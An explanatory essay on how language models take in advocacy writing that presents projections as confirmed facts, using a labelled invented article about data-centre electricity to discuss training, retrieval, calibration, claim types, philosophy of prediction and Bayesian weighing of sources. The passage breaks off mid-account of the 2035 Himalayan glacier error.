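# How AI systems should weigh advocacy writing that states forecasts as established fact

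## How advocacy writing reaches a language model

Advocacy writing is text meant to win support for a position or policy. Campaign groups, trade associations, companies and newspaper columnists all produce it. Plenty of it is accurate, but it often presents measured facts, forecasts and rumours with the same confidence, which makes it harder for readers to tell what is true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, take in a great deal of this writing and pass some of it on to people who never see the original.

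The short article below is constructed. Nobody published it, though sentences like these are common in print.

1. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.
2. The International Energy Agency has confirmed that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030.
3. Household bills in our region will rise by 40 per cent.
4. Executives privately admit that blackouts have been priced in.
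5. Parliament must halt new connections now.

Data centres are the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, among much else. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

### Checking the article against the agency's figures

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and scenarios. Sentence 1 is consistent with its 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which puts data centres' electricity consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, up 17 per cent from 2024.

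Sentence 2 uses a real number but the wrong verb. In the same analysis, the agency calls 950 terawatt-hours its central projection for 2030. The figure of 1,000 is newer and comes from the agency's annual World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that data centres "could" use roughly that much under the Stated Policies Scenario.

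Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, written for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that the outlook always contains several scenarios, each a possible future under different assumptions. The Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep their pledges. A stricter scenario counts only policies already in law or in force. Another starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5C by 2100 and works backwards to what the energy system would have to do. The 1,000 is therefore an estimate of how much electricity would follow from a given set of policies. The agency did not confirm it, and nobody in 2026 could confirm a quantity for 2030.

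A reader who took "around 1,000, probably" from sentence 2 would be about as well informed as anyone. The agency's numbers have also been fairly steady. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports an IEA projection of about 945 terawatt-hours in April 2025, so the estimate has moved by roughly 6 per cent in a year and a half. But steady projections can still all miss in the same direction, and the agency lists several things that could change the outcome. The energy that an AI system needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Newer uses, such as generating video or carrying out long tasks as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. A shortage of memory chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027, and the building boom now depends on outside investors staying confident.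 The agency thinks the bottlenecks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, and it sees room for higher demand afterwards. The word "confirmed" leaves out all of this uncertainty and uses the agency's authority to support a statement the agency never made.

Ordinary news reporting also drops the conditions from forecasts, though to a lesser degree. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that consumption "will reach" about 1,000 terawatt-hours, but omits the scenario. The headline of Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, uses "will" where Euronews uses "could". Neither writer is campaigning for anything, but headlines are short, and conditions are the easiest part of a sentence to cut. Advocates face the same pressures and also have a motive to leave the conditions out.

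The agency's analysis also applies to sentence 3. New data centres can raise prices where supply is already tight, because they prompt new investment, but they can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because steady extra demand spreads the fixed costs of plants and grids. The effect depends heavily on how regulators divide the costs. The analysis doesn't support a flat 40 per cent figure for a region the writer doesn't name. No reader can check sentence 4, and sentence 5 is a demand.

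### Training

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers. Training is the process that sets them.

Suppose the constructed article is somewhere in the training text, and the model has got as far as "The International Energy Agency has". At this point it might give the word "projected" a probability of 30 per cent and "confirmed" only 2 per cent. The article continues with "confirmed". The usual measure of error, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next:

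loss = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. If the probability of "confirmed" rose to 3 per cent, the loss would fall to about 3.5. (Both percentages are invented, and a single step normally changes a probability much less than this.) The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else, because all of these help to predict what comes next.

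That formula has no term for truth, so the arithmetic is the same whether "confirmed" came from the agency's press office, a campaign leaflet or a parody. The model usually has no information about who wrote the passage, although a byline or web address sometimes survives in the text and can affect the predictions like any other words. Training text does not normally come with labels for the author's purpose or how often the author has been right before. The model is trained to predict Euronews's "could" and Morales's "will" in the same way.

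Developers usually follow this with finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They might use a few thousand examples of good answers to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. The parameters change in much the same way as before. Because developers choose the examples, they can show the model what a careful answer looks like, such as one that credits a projection to the agency that made it and keeps the condition the projection depends on.

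Training on an article slightly changes a great many of the model's parameters. The model can sometimes recite a passage that appeared many times in its training data, but it has no stored articles to consult. When asked how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, it may well answer "1,000 terawatt-hours" with no record of where the number came from. It may add "according to the International Energy Agency", but that attribution is also a prediction, and the model would produce it just as readily if the number had appeared only in leaflets.

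### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and placing them in the model's input. When a person asks about data centres and electricity bills, the system turns the question into one or more searches, a search engine or database returns some pages, and software copies text from those pages into the input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this combined input, often with links. If the constructed article is among the pages, all five of its sentences appear in the input word for word. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the sentences are gone once the conversation ends.

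Whether advocacy writing reaches a language model through search depends largely on which pages the search can reach. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running a public website that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Iceland was about to vote on whether to resume talks on joining, so partisan material was easy to find. The researchers had one system, built on Google's Gemini models, answer 287 questions twice, first in a mode that drew on about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and also in a mode that searched the open web with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five specialists then reviewed answers from both modes and flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

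Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers (35 per cent), most often as untrustworthy. They flagged far fewer sources in the curated collection, and only for being out of date (the articles were from 2011 to 2013). But the curated collection often had nothing on a question, and then the model declined to answer, whereas the open web nearly always has something relevant. In a separate comparison, the researchers added a list of trusted websites to the model's instructions, and the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 per cent. Asking a model to avoid advocacy is evidently a weak filter. The questions were generated for the study and were in a small language, so the 35 per cent figure should not be applied to English or to everyday use. The mechanism is more general, because a search on a contested question will return material written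 by the people contesting it.

Einarsson and colleagues consider outlets that exist to argue a position a legitimate part of democratic debate, but distinguish them from edited sources for facts.

### What a reader can still check

The two routes differ most in whether a claim can be traced to its source. When a model takes the 1,000 figure from a retrieved page, it can link to the page, and anyone who follows the link will find a campaigner's article with no reference to the agency's report. The reader can then discount the claim or look for the original, and a developer can do the same across thousands of logged answers. If the model reliably produces the figure because of its training, people can still check it against the facts, but they can't trace the answer back to the article and see who wrote it.

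Training and retrieval also differ in speed. Training text that ended in the summer of 2025 could have included the 945 figure but not the 1,000, while a system with retrieval can pick up a new number as soon as a search engine lists the page. It can pick up false claims just as quickly. Einarsson and colleagues report that a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page and, within a day, saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact.

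Training and retrieval mix in practice, because training affects how a model reads the pages it retrieves. Whether it treats "has confirmed" as odd in a statement about 2030 depends on what it learned in training. A search engine gives a ranked list, so people see several sources and choose among them. A chatbot gives one answer, in which a campaigner's sentence and an agency's may be hard to tell apart, and links to the sources help only readers who have some reason to open them.

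### Calibration

Ideally, that single voice would sound as sure as the evidence warrants. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true. Suppose a model makes 50 forecasts and gives each an 80 per cent chance. If 40 come true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, which is 60 per cent, it was overconfident.

Wording conveys confidence just as numbers do. If a model repeated the same 50 forecasts using "will", most readers would be close to certain of each one, and if only 30 came true, the gap between their confidence and the forecasts' accuracy would be wider than before. Calibration is also measured across many claims, so one forecast that happens to come true is little evidence of it. Even if data centres do use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, it will still have been wrong to call that figure "confirmed" in 2026.

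### How many people get news this way

The share of people who get news from chatbots is small but growing. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), a chapter of the Digital News Report, reports that 10 per cent of people now use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The full report (Reuters Institute, 2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. Use is higher in the youngest age group, at 17 per cent, than in the oldest, at 5 per cent. Press Gazette notes that the figure is not rising in the UK or the US.

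Among people who use chatbots for news, 34 per cent ask them to summarise it and 33 per cent ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. So a good number of people already ask chatbots to make the kind of judgement that the constructed article calls for. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a study by European public broadcasters that found significant issues in 45 per cent of assistants' answers.

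In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news. Four per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19 per cent for search engines. That would be over four in ten of the people who use chatbots for news. These figures are self-reported and probably too high, but even so, most of these users mostly rely on the chatbot's answer without opening the source.

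For them, whatever the model does with the five sentences is final. Its developers therefore have to decide how much weight the model should give an advocate's word when judging whether a claim is true, and how it should word the claim when passing it on, including whom to credit and how certain to sound. They also need a test of whether the model does each of these well.

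## Telling measurements, projections, forecasts and uncheckable claims apart

No single kind of evidence could settle the claims in all five sentences of the constructed article. Electricity statistics are direct evidence for or against sentence 1 and will be evidence for or against sentence 2 in a few years, but they will never show whether Parliament should act. A model therefore has to identify what kind of claim each sentence makes before it can weigh the article.

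### The kinds of claim

A measurement is a claim about the present or past based on observing or counting something. It can still be an estimate. No single meter covers the world's data centres, so analysts piece together a figure like 485 terawatt-hours for their electricity use from partial records, and may later revise it.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, made before anyone knows the outcome. A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, and a scenario is the set of assumptions behind it. An uncheckable claim, like a measurement, is about the present or past, but the reader has no practical way to confirm or refute it. A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, fair or not worth the money. A prescription is a statement of what somebody should do.

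Two questions sort most of these: when can a reader check the claim, and does it depend on stated assumptions?

| Kind of claim | Example | When can a reader check it? | Stated assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 | Now | No |
| Forecast | They will use 1,000 in 2030 | Later | Usually none |
| Projection | With the policies governments have firmly developed, they would use about 1,000 in 2030 | The calculation now, the outcome later | Yes |
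| Uncheckable claim | Executives privately admit that blackouts have been priced in | Never, for an ordinary reader | No |
| Value judgement | Low household bills matter more than new data centres | Never by evidence alone | No |
| Prescription | Parliament must halt new connections now | Never by evidence alone | No |

A scenario has no row because it is a supposition, and nobody has to believe a supposition to calculate with it.

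The gap between a projection and a forecast is easy to underrate. To get from the agency's projection to a forecast, someone has to judge how likely the assumptions are and what would happen if they failed:

P(about 1,000) = P(policies hold) × P(about 1,000 if they hold) + P(policies change) × P(about 1,000 if they change)

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the policies hold, a 70 per cent chance of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours if they do, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, or 50 per cent. These three probabilities are invented, because a projection doesn't supply them. A writer who changes "would, under these policies" to "will" has in effect chosen all three without showing them to the reader.

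### What it would take to confirm the five sentences

Sentence 1 is a measurement, and it matches the agency's published figure. A reader could be more confident after finding a second estimate made by another method.

Sentence 2 makes two claims. One is that the IEA confirmed something, which the agency's own publications already show to be false. The other is a forecast about consumption in 2030, which can't be checked until statistics for that year appear. Advocacy writing often combines claims this way, and a single verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole sentence will be wrong about at least one of them.

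Sentence 3 is a forecast, but a reader can't check it without knowing the region, year and tariff, and whether the 40 per cent includes general inflation. Without a deadline, it is almost certain to come true. If bills rose only with inflation of 3 per cent a year, they would be 40 per cent higher after ln(1.4) / ln(1.03) ≈ 11.4 years, even if data centres had no effect. The article also implies that data centres are the cause, and confirming that would require an estimate of what bills would have been without them.

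Readers who weren't present can't check sentence 4. It names no executive, company or occasion, and "priced in" might mean that investors expect blackouts or that a firm has budgeted for them. With a named speaker, a recording or a board paper, readers could check it like any other claim about the past. A reporter with good notes may be able to check it already. Calling a claim uncheckable means that the reader lacks the evidence to check it, and many such claims are true.

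Sentence 5 is a demand, so nothing could confirm it. A reader can check the support for it, such as whether new connections raise bills in that region and whether Parliament has the power to stop those connections. The demand also depends on a value judgement, which the article never states, about how to weigh higher bills against whatever the data centres provide.

### Some hard cases

"The sun will rise tomorrow" is a forecast, but it is about as certain as any measurement. Calling a claim a forecast therefore identifies its type without indicating how doubtful it is. A model that softened every statement about the future would write that the sun "may" rise, which is badly underconfident.

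The statement "The treaty will enter into force on 1 January 2028" combines a report of the start date in the treaty's text, which a reader can look up, with a forecast that no government will delay or abandon the treaty. People usually mean the report and take the forecast for granted, which is reasonable where delays are rare.

Population projections depend on assumptions about births, deaths and migration. But everyone who will be 30 in 2050 has already been born, so the projection for that age group starts from a count of living people, and treating it as a forecast adds little risk. Projections of electricity demand from data centres have no comparable count to start from, because companies have not yet built many of those data centres.

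A forecast whose date has passed is still a forecast, because its author made it without knowing the outcome, but readers can now check it and researchers can score it. Language models' training text contains a great many of these forecasts, in old pages about what would happen by 2020 or 2025. Such a page is poor evidence that the predicted event happened. Ninan (2022), in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future*, considers people who are in a position to say that something will happen but not, later, that it did happen, although their evidence hasn't changed. Ninan concludes that they lose knowledge simply by moving through time. Iacona (2026), in *On Ninan's Puzzle of Easy Foreknowledge*, thinks one can explain the cases without treating knowledge of the future as very different from knowledge of the past. Whoever is right, a model should not turn an old "will open in 2025" into "opened in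 2025" without looking for newer evidence.

Finally, a true figure can be attributed to the wrong source. An article might say that the World Health Organization measured data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, when the number matches the IEA's and the attribution to the WHO is invented. A model that checks only the number will accept the sentence, and may then repeat the false attribution.

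### Why "fact or opinion" is too coarse

Schools and fact-checkers often use a simpler scheme that sorts statements into factual statements and opinions. The best-known test of how well people apply it is the Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), in which 5,035 US adults classified short statements about public affairs. Respondents had to call a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought it was accurate, and an opinion if it rested on the values and beliefs of whoever made it, whether or not they agreed with it.

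Five of the statements were factual and five were opinions. Only 26 per cent of respondents classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 per cent classified all five opinions correctly. Many more got at least three out of five right, 72 per cent for the factual statements and 78 per cent for the opinions, but someone guessing at random would do that half the time.

Party loyalty affected the answers. "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" is a factual statement, and 89 per cent of Democrats labelled it as one, against 63 per cent of Republicans. Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans (37 against 17 per cent) to call it factual that a $15 minimum wage is essential to the economy's health. Naming the news outlet made little difference. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) found that Americans did worse, with unsystematic mistakes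 and partisan mistakes each more common than correct answers.

Some of these errors may come from people sorting statements by whether they believed them. When respondents in the Pew study called a factual statement an opinion, they mostly disagreed with it too, which suggests that some used "opinion" to mean "wrong". Because all five factual statements were true, someone who sorted by belief and knew the news could have done well on them. The study therefore can't fully separate the skill of classifying statements from knowledge of the news.

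Two other statements are more relevant to advocacy writing. The researchers called them "borderline" because they fitted neither the factual nor the opinion category. One was "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." Evidence bears on this claim, but nobody yet knew what such a policy would do. When respondents had to choose between the two categories, 74 per cent chose opinion. The minimum-wage statement, which Mitchell and colleagues classed as opinion, has a similar problem because it implies a claim about how the economy would fare without the rise.

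Forecasts fit poorly into this scheme. If a reader classes the IEA's projection as opinion, it gets the same label as a columnist's hunch, despite the work behind it. Classing it as fact leads to claims such as "the agency has confirmed". Sentence 4 is also a poor fit. It is probably factual by Pew's definition, since evidence could in principle settle it, but that gives it the same label as a published statistic. Fact-checking organisations use much the same definition to decide what they can check, so forecasts can go entirely unchecked, even though they provide much of the persuasive force of an article like this one.

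### Whether anyone can properly assert that something will happen

Philosophers have long asked whether it is ever proper to assert sentences like "bills will rise by 40 per cent". In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considers a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. If it is already true today that there will be a battle, it seems that nothing anyone does tonight can prevent it, and deliberating about it is pointless. Aristotle accepts that there must either be a battle or not be one. On the traditional reading, which some scholars dispute, he avoids fatalism by denying that either prediction is true yet. That would leave an honest speaker with nothing true to assert about tomorrow. In *Assertion Troubles*, Cariani (2021) argues that this view is incompatible with the fact that people do assert things about an unsettled future.

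The modern debate is mostly about knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that we must assert only what we know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that he thinks this rule defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess, and that he compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without authority. By this standard, sentence 3 was an improper assertion, and would be even if bills later rose by exactly 40 per cent.

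In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, Benton (2012) argues that the rule against asserting what you don't know applies even to forecasts. He is responding to Matthew Weiner's example of Jack Aubrey, a naval captain with long experience of fighting the French. After watching their ships all day, Aubrey tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He doesn't know this, yet the remark seems proper. Benton replies that Aubrey could not comfortably add "but I don't know that they will", and that the lieutenant is entitled to ask how he knows. In Weiner's own version, Aubrey responds by retreating to "my prediction is that they will". Benton thinks unqualified predictions seem acceptable because everyone present understands that a decision is urgent and that knowledge isn't available, so people don't enforce the rule.

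Benton and Turri's *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (2013) gives predicting a weaker rule than asserting: one may predict something if and only if one properly expects it, which roughly means that one's evidence makes it more likely than not. On their scale of commitment, a guess needs no evidence, a prediction needs proper expectation, an assertion needs knowledge, and a guarantee requires knowing that one knows. They reject the view, which they nickname "iffy", that predictions must have future-directed content, because cosmologists predict things about the early universe. Cariani's *On Predicting* builds on their account and holds that the future element in a prediction is the moment of discovery.

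The same words can make a stronger or weaker claim depending on context. When somebody asks who you predict will win a close election, "Obama will win" is plausibly a mere prediction, and "How do you know?" would be an odd reply. The constructed article was not written in reply to a request for a prediction, and its use of "confirmed" suggests something closer to a guarantee. If its author had written "I predict that bills will rise by 40 per cent", evidence that the rise was more likely than not would have been enough.

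It is tempting to blame the word "will" for the extra certainty, but that is probably a mistake. Cariani and Santorio (2017), in *Will done Better*, propose that "will" picks out one course of history, the actual one, from all those compatible with the past:

"will A" is true in history w if and only if A is true in s(w, H)

H is the set of histories that match w up to now, and s is a function that selects one of them. Since w is in H, the rules for s require it to select w. A simple sentence like "it will rain" is therefore true exactly when it does rain, and P(will A) = P(A). If a coin is fair, "the coin will land tails" then deserves a credence (a degree of belief) of one half, which is the natural answer. Rival theories take "will" to mean that something happens in all the leading open possibilities. They imply that anyone who knows the coin is fair should give the sentence a credence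 of zero, which can't be right.

If this account is correct, "will" doesn't express any particular probability. A forecaster who is 55 per cent sure and one who is 99 per cent sure can use the same sentence with the same meaning, and it sounds certain because they state it without qualification. The theory doesn't settle when it is proper to do that. Cariani and Santorio observe in *Selection Function Semantics for Will* that "The 2022 World Cup will take place in Qatar" seemed fine to assert well before the tournament, even though a chain of flukes could have moved it. One explanation they explore, without claiming it works as it stands, is that making such an assertion is like placing a bet.

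### What a reader can recover from a flat forecast

There is a decent case for leaving unhedged forecasts as they are. Besson and Hattiangadi argue in *Assertion and the Future* that our practice doesn't support the idea that such assertions are systematically faulty, and even suggests that the knowledge rule governs them. Some philosophers are more permissive and allow people to assert things they consider less likely than not. Readers also know that nobody has observed 2030 yet, so most adults presumably added some doubt of their own when Morales's headline used "will" where Euronews used "could". Hedging every sentence would make prose longer and, for near-certain forecasts such as tomorrow's sunrise, less accurate.

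Readers can only discount all of an article's forecasts by the same amount. Suppose an article states ten forecasts as fact, five of them 95 per cent likely and five 55 per cent likely. An experienced reader might treat all ten as 75 per cent likely and be right on average. But that reader would be 20 points too low on half of them and 20 points too high on the rest, and couldn't tell which were which. The author may have known, but once they have written "will" for both "is projected to" and "might", readers can recover the difference only from the original sources.

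Print also takes away the chance to question the speaker, which Benton's defence relies on. Aubrey's lieutenant could ask him how he knew, and got a more careful answer. A reader of the constructed article can't ask, and a reader of a chatbot's summary is even further from anyone who could reply. This seems a better objection to forecasts stated as fact in advocacy than the disputed claim that they break a rule of language. The objection is weaker where the probability is close to 100 per cent, as with the sunrise and most timetables, because there is hardly any uncertainty to leave out.

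### Marking who is committed to what

Linguists have a method for recording how certain a text presents an event as being, and according to whom. The standard example is FactBank, a collection of news texts that Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky described in 2009. It covers 208 documents and about 9,500 events. For each event, human annotators recorded whether a source presents it as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. They could also mark either judgement as unknown. Agreement between annotators was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

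The scheme's most useful feature for advocacy writing is that one event can have several labels, one for each source. In "the agency said that demand doubled", the agency presents the doubling as certain, while the writer takes no position. But "confirmed" in sentence 2 and "admit" in sentence 4 normally commit the writer as well as the people cited. Replacing "admit" with "claim" in sentence 4 would still attribute the same words to the same unnamed people, but would leave the writer uncommitted.

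FactBank's labels describe how committed an author is to a claim, not whether the claim is true or whether anyone could check it. Under its definitions, sentences 1 and 3 would get the same label, since the author presents both the 485 terawatt-hours and the rise in bills as certain. A model therefore needs to sort claims both by the author's commitment and by whether they can be checked. When an author is fully committed to a claim that nobody can yet check, the claim is a forecast stated as established fact.

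### How well models draw these distinctions

Suzgun and colleagues tested part of this skill with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks about fact, belief and knowledge. *Belief in the Machine*, a 2024 preprint, introduced the set, and *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reported results for 24 models. In one task, a user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. Both models are now well behind the most capable ones.

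Judging an advocate's article mostly involves other people's beliefs, which the models handled better than first-person ones. The public leaderboard for the preprint *Belief in the Machine* gives average accuracy of 80.7 per cent on tasks about third-person beliefs and 54.4 per cent on tasks about first-person beliefs. It also reports that models lacked a firm grasp of the rule that one can only know what is true. This matters for words like "confirmed", which similarly imply that a claim is true.

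A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), suggests that much of the failure was a misunderstanding. It tested ten openly available models on the belief task with 18 phrasings. On average, accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones when the user wrote "I vaguely remember", and 28 points higher with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The five largest models did well when users said they were anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent confident, but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when users said they were 100 per cent confident.

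In about 43 per cent of a sample of the models' written reasoning, the model started checking whether X was true, which nobody had asked. On false claims, those answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction forbidding fact-checking, accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four common phrasings such as "I think". Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37 per cent. The models could evidently do the task but were answering a different question, much as some of Pew's respondents seem to have done.

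With advocacy writing, it is therefore best to ask a model separately what the author claims and whether it is true. A developer who simply tells a model to fact-check everything may get a worse account of what the campaigner wrote. However, the evidence comes from single-turn questions in one benchmark, KaBLE, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models. KaBLE also uses only statements that are clearly true or clearly false, so it contains nothing like sentence 3, which is not yet true or false.

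Recognising that a sentence is about the future is a separate skill. In *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions*, Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt (2025) collected 19,540 sentences from Wikipedia, about half of them about events that were still in the future at the time of writing. They hid dates and giveaway phrases such as "plans to", so models had to rely on the remaining context. Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, was right 75.9 per cent of the time with no examples, 77.9 per cent with five, and 93.4 per cent after finetuning on the researchers' data. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older type of model, reached 91.3 per cent after the same kind of training, so the task doesn't seem to need a large model when good training examples are available.

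These scores probably understate what a model can do with ordinary text, where "will" and "in 2030" are visible. They are also somewhat unreliable, because another program assigned most of the labels, and its agreement with human annotators on a sample of 2,000 was 0.76 on the same kappa scale. Neither KaBLE nor the Wikipedia sentences test whether a model notices that "has confirmed" doesn't belong with "will use" in sentence 2, which is harder than noticing the future tense.

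## How much an advocate's claim should count as evidence

A reader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that household bills will rise by 40 per cent, then read the author's flat statement in sentence 3 of the constructed article that they will. How much the reader should change that estimate depends mostly on how likely the author was to write the sentence if it were false.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

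Write H for the claim and E for the fact that a particular source has made it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H for someone who has seen E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for not-H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds that a claim is true after hearing a source state it equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the source would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would if the claim were false. The probability that the claim is true is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

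Nobody can give sentence 3 a probability until it has a place and a deadline. Here it means that average bills in one named county will be at least 40 per cent higher in 2030 than in 2025, after inflation. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.25. A campaigner against data centres would very probably predict the rise if it were coming, and quite probably even if it were not. A forecaster with nothing at stake would seldom predict it without good reason.

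| Source | Chance of making the claim if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Disinterested forecaster | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.64 |

These chances are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. The advocate is more likely than the forecaster to announce a real rise, but the advocate's announcement is much weaker evidence because the advocate also announces so many rises that don't happen. Someone unsure of the advocate's ratio could try values from 1 to 2, which give probabilities from 0.20 to 0.33.

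A reader can use the same numbers to weigh a campaigner's silence. The campaigner says nothing about bills with probability 0.1 if the rise is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. That ratio of 0.25 lowers the reader's probability of a rise from 0.20 to about 0.06, so the reader learns more from the campaigner's silence than from a claim that bills will rise. A concession is even stronger evidence, because few campaigners against data centres would write that bills will stay flat unless the evidence forced them to.

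The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann used this kind of reasoning to build a theory of witnesses in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their simplest model, a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and says yes with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. The advocate in the table behaves like a witness who has a 30 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise says yes about 86 per cent of the time. The forecaster behaves like one who has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise says yes 25 per cent of the time.

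In this model, the claim also changes how reliable its source seems. Because the claim was improbable to begin with, hearing it lowers the probability that the advocate is reliable from 0.30 to 0.09, while the forecaster's falls only from 0.60 to 0.55. McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that an improbable report does not always make a witness less credible. Any particular winning number in a fair lottery is improbable, but only because it is so specific, and nobody distrusts a person for reading one out. "Exactly 40 per cent" is also improbable partly because it is specific, but a large rise is what the advocate would want readers to expect, and that part of the claim should count against the advocate.

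No model of source reliability is generally accepted. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared Bovens and Hartmann's model with Erik Olsson's, which also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. They found surprising similarities between the two in simulations, but also some differences that matter. Both models leave open important questions about how people ought to reason. Neither fits advocates neatly, because advocates choose what to say for its effect.

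### Five copies of one claim

If the reader finds sentence 3 on five websites and treats them as independent, he or she multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times. The combined ratio is about 7.6, which raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.65, as much as the disinterested forecaster's claim did. That would be right if five campaigners had each studied the county's tariffs separately and each was as informative as the one in the table.

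But suppose four of the sites copied the fifth without checking. They would have copied the claim whether it was true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 0.27. A language model that retrieves ten such pages should therefore not count the copies as additional evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers laypeople choosing between rival experts and argues that a follower's agreement adds nothing if the follower would accept whatever the leader believes, true or not. A guru with a thousand disciples is then still one source. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Repeating a claim can add evidence if the person repeating it is less likely to do so when it is false. Suppose an editor calls the electricity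 regulator to check the campaigner's claim, and so prints it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The editor's decision to print has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying this by the campaigner's 1.5 gives 3, which should raise the reader's probability to 0.43.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true." In such cases, several independent witnesses who give the same implausible account can deserve more confidence than witnesses who agree on a plausible one, because guessers rarely give the same odd answer by chance. On the web, though, copying explains most odd agreements, and a shared mistake is about the best evidence of copying.

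### The Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues (2010) traced the date from the IPCC back to a report by the conservation group WWF, then to a magazine story, then to an unpublished study. That became the usual account, but the actual route was more complicated, and the claim lost information useful to readers at almost every step.

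One of the numbers comes from the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who wrote in a 1996 paper that all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999, Mridula Chettri wrote in the Indian magazine Down To Earth that Kotlyakov had predicted the same shrinkage by 2035. Her article had the last three digits of the year in a different order, and it seemed to apply his figures to the Himalayas instead of to all glaciers outside the polar regions.

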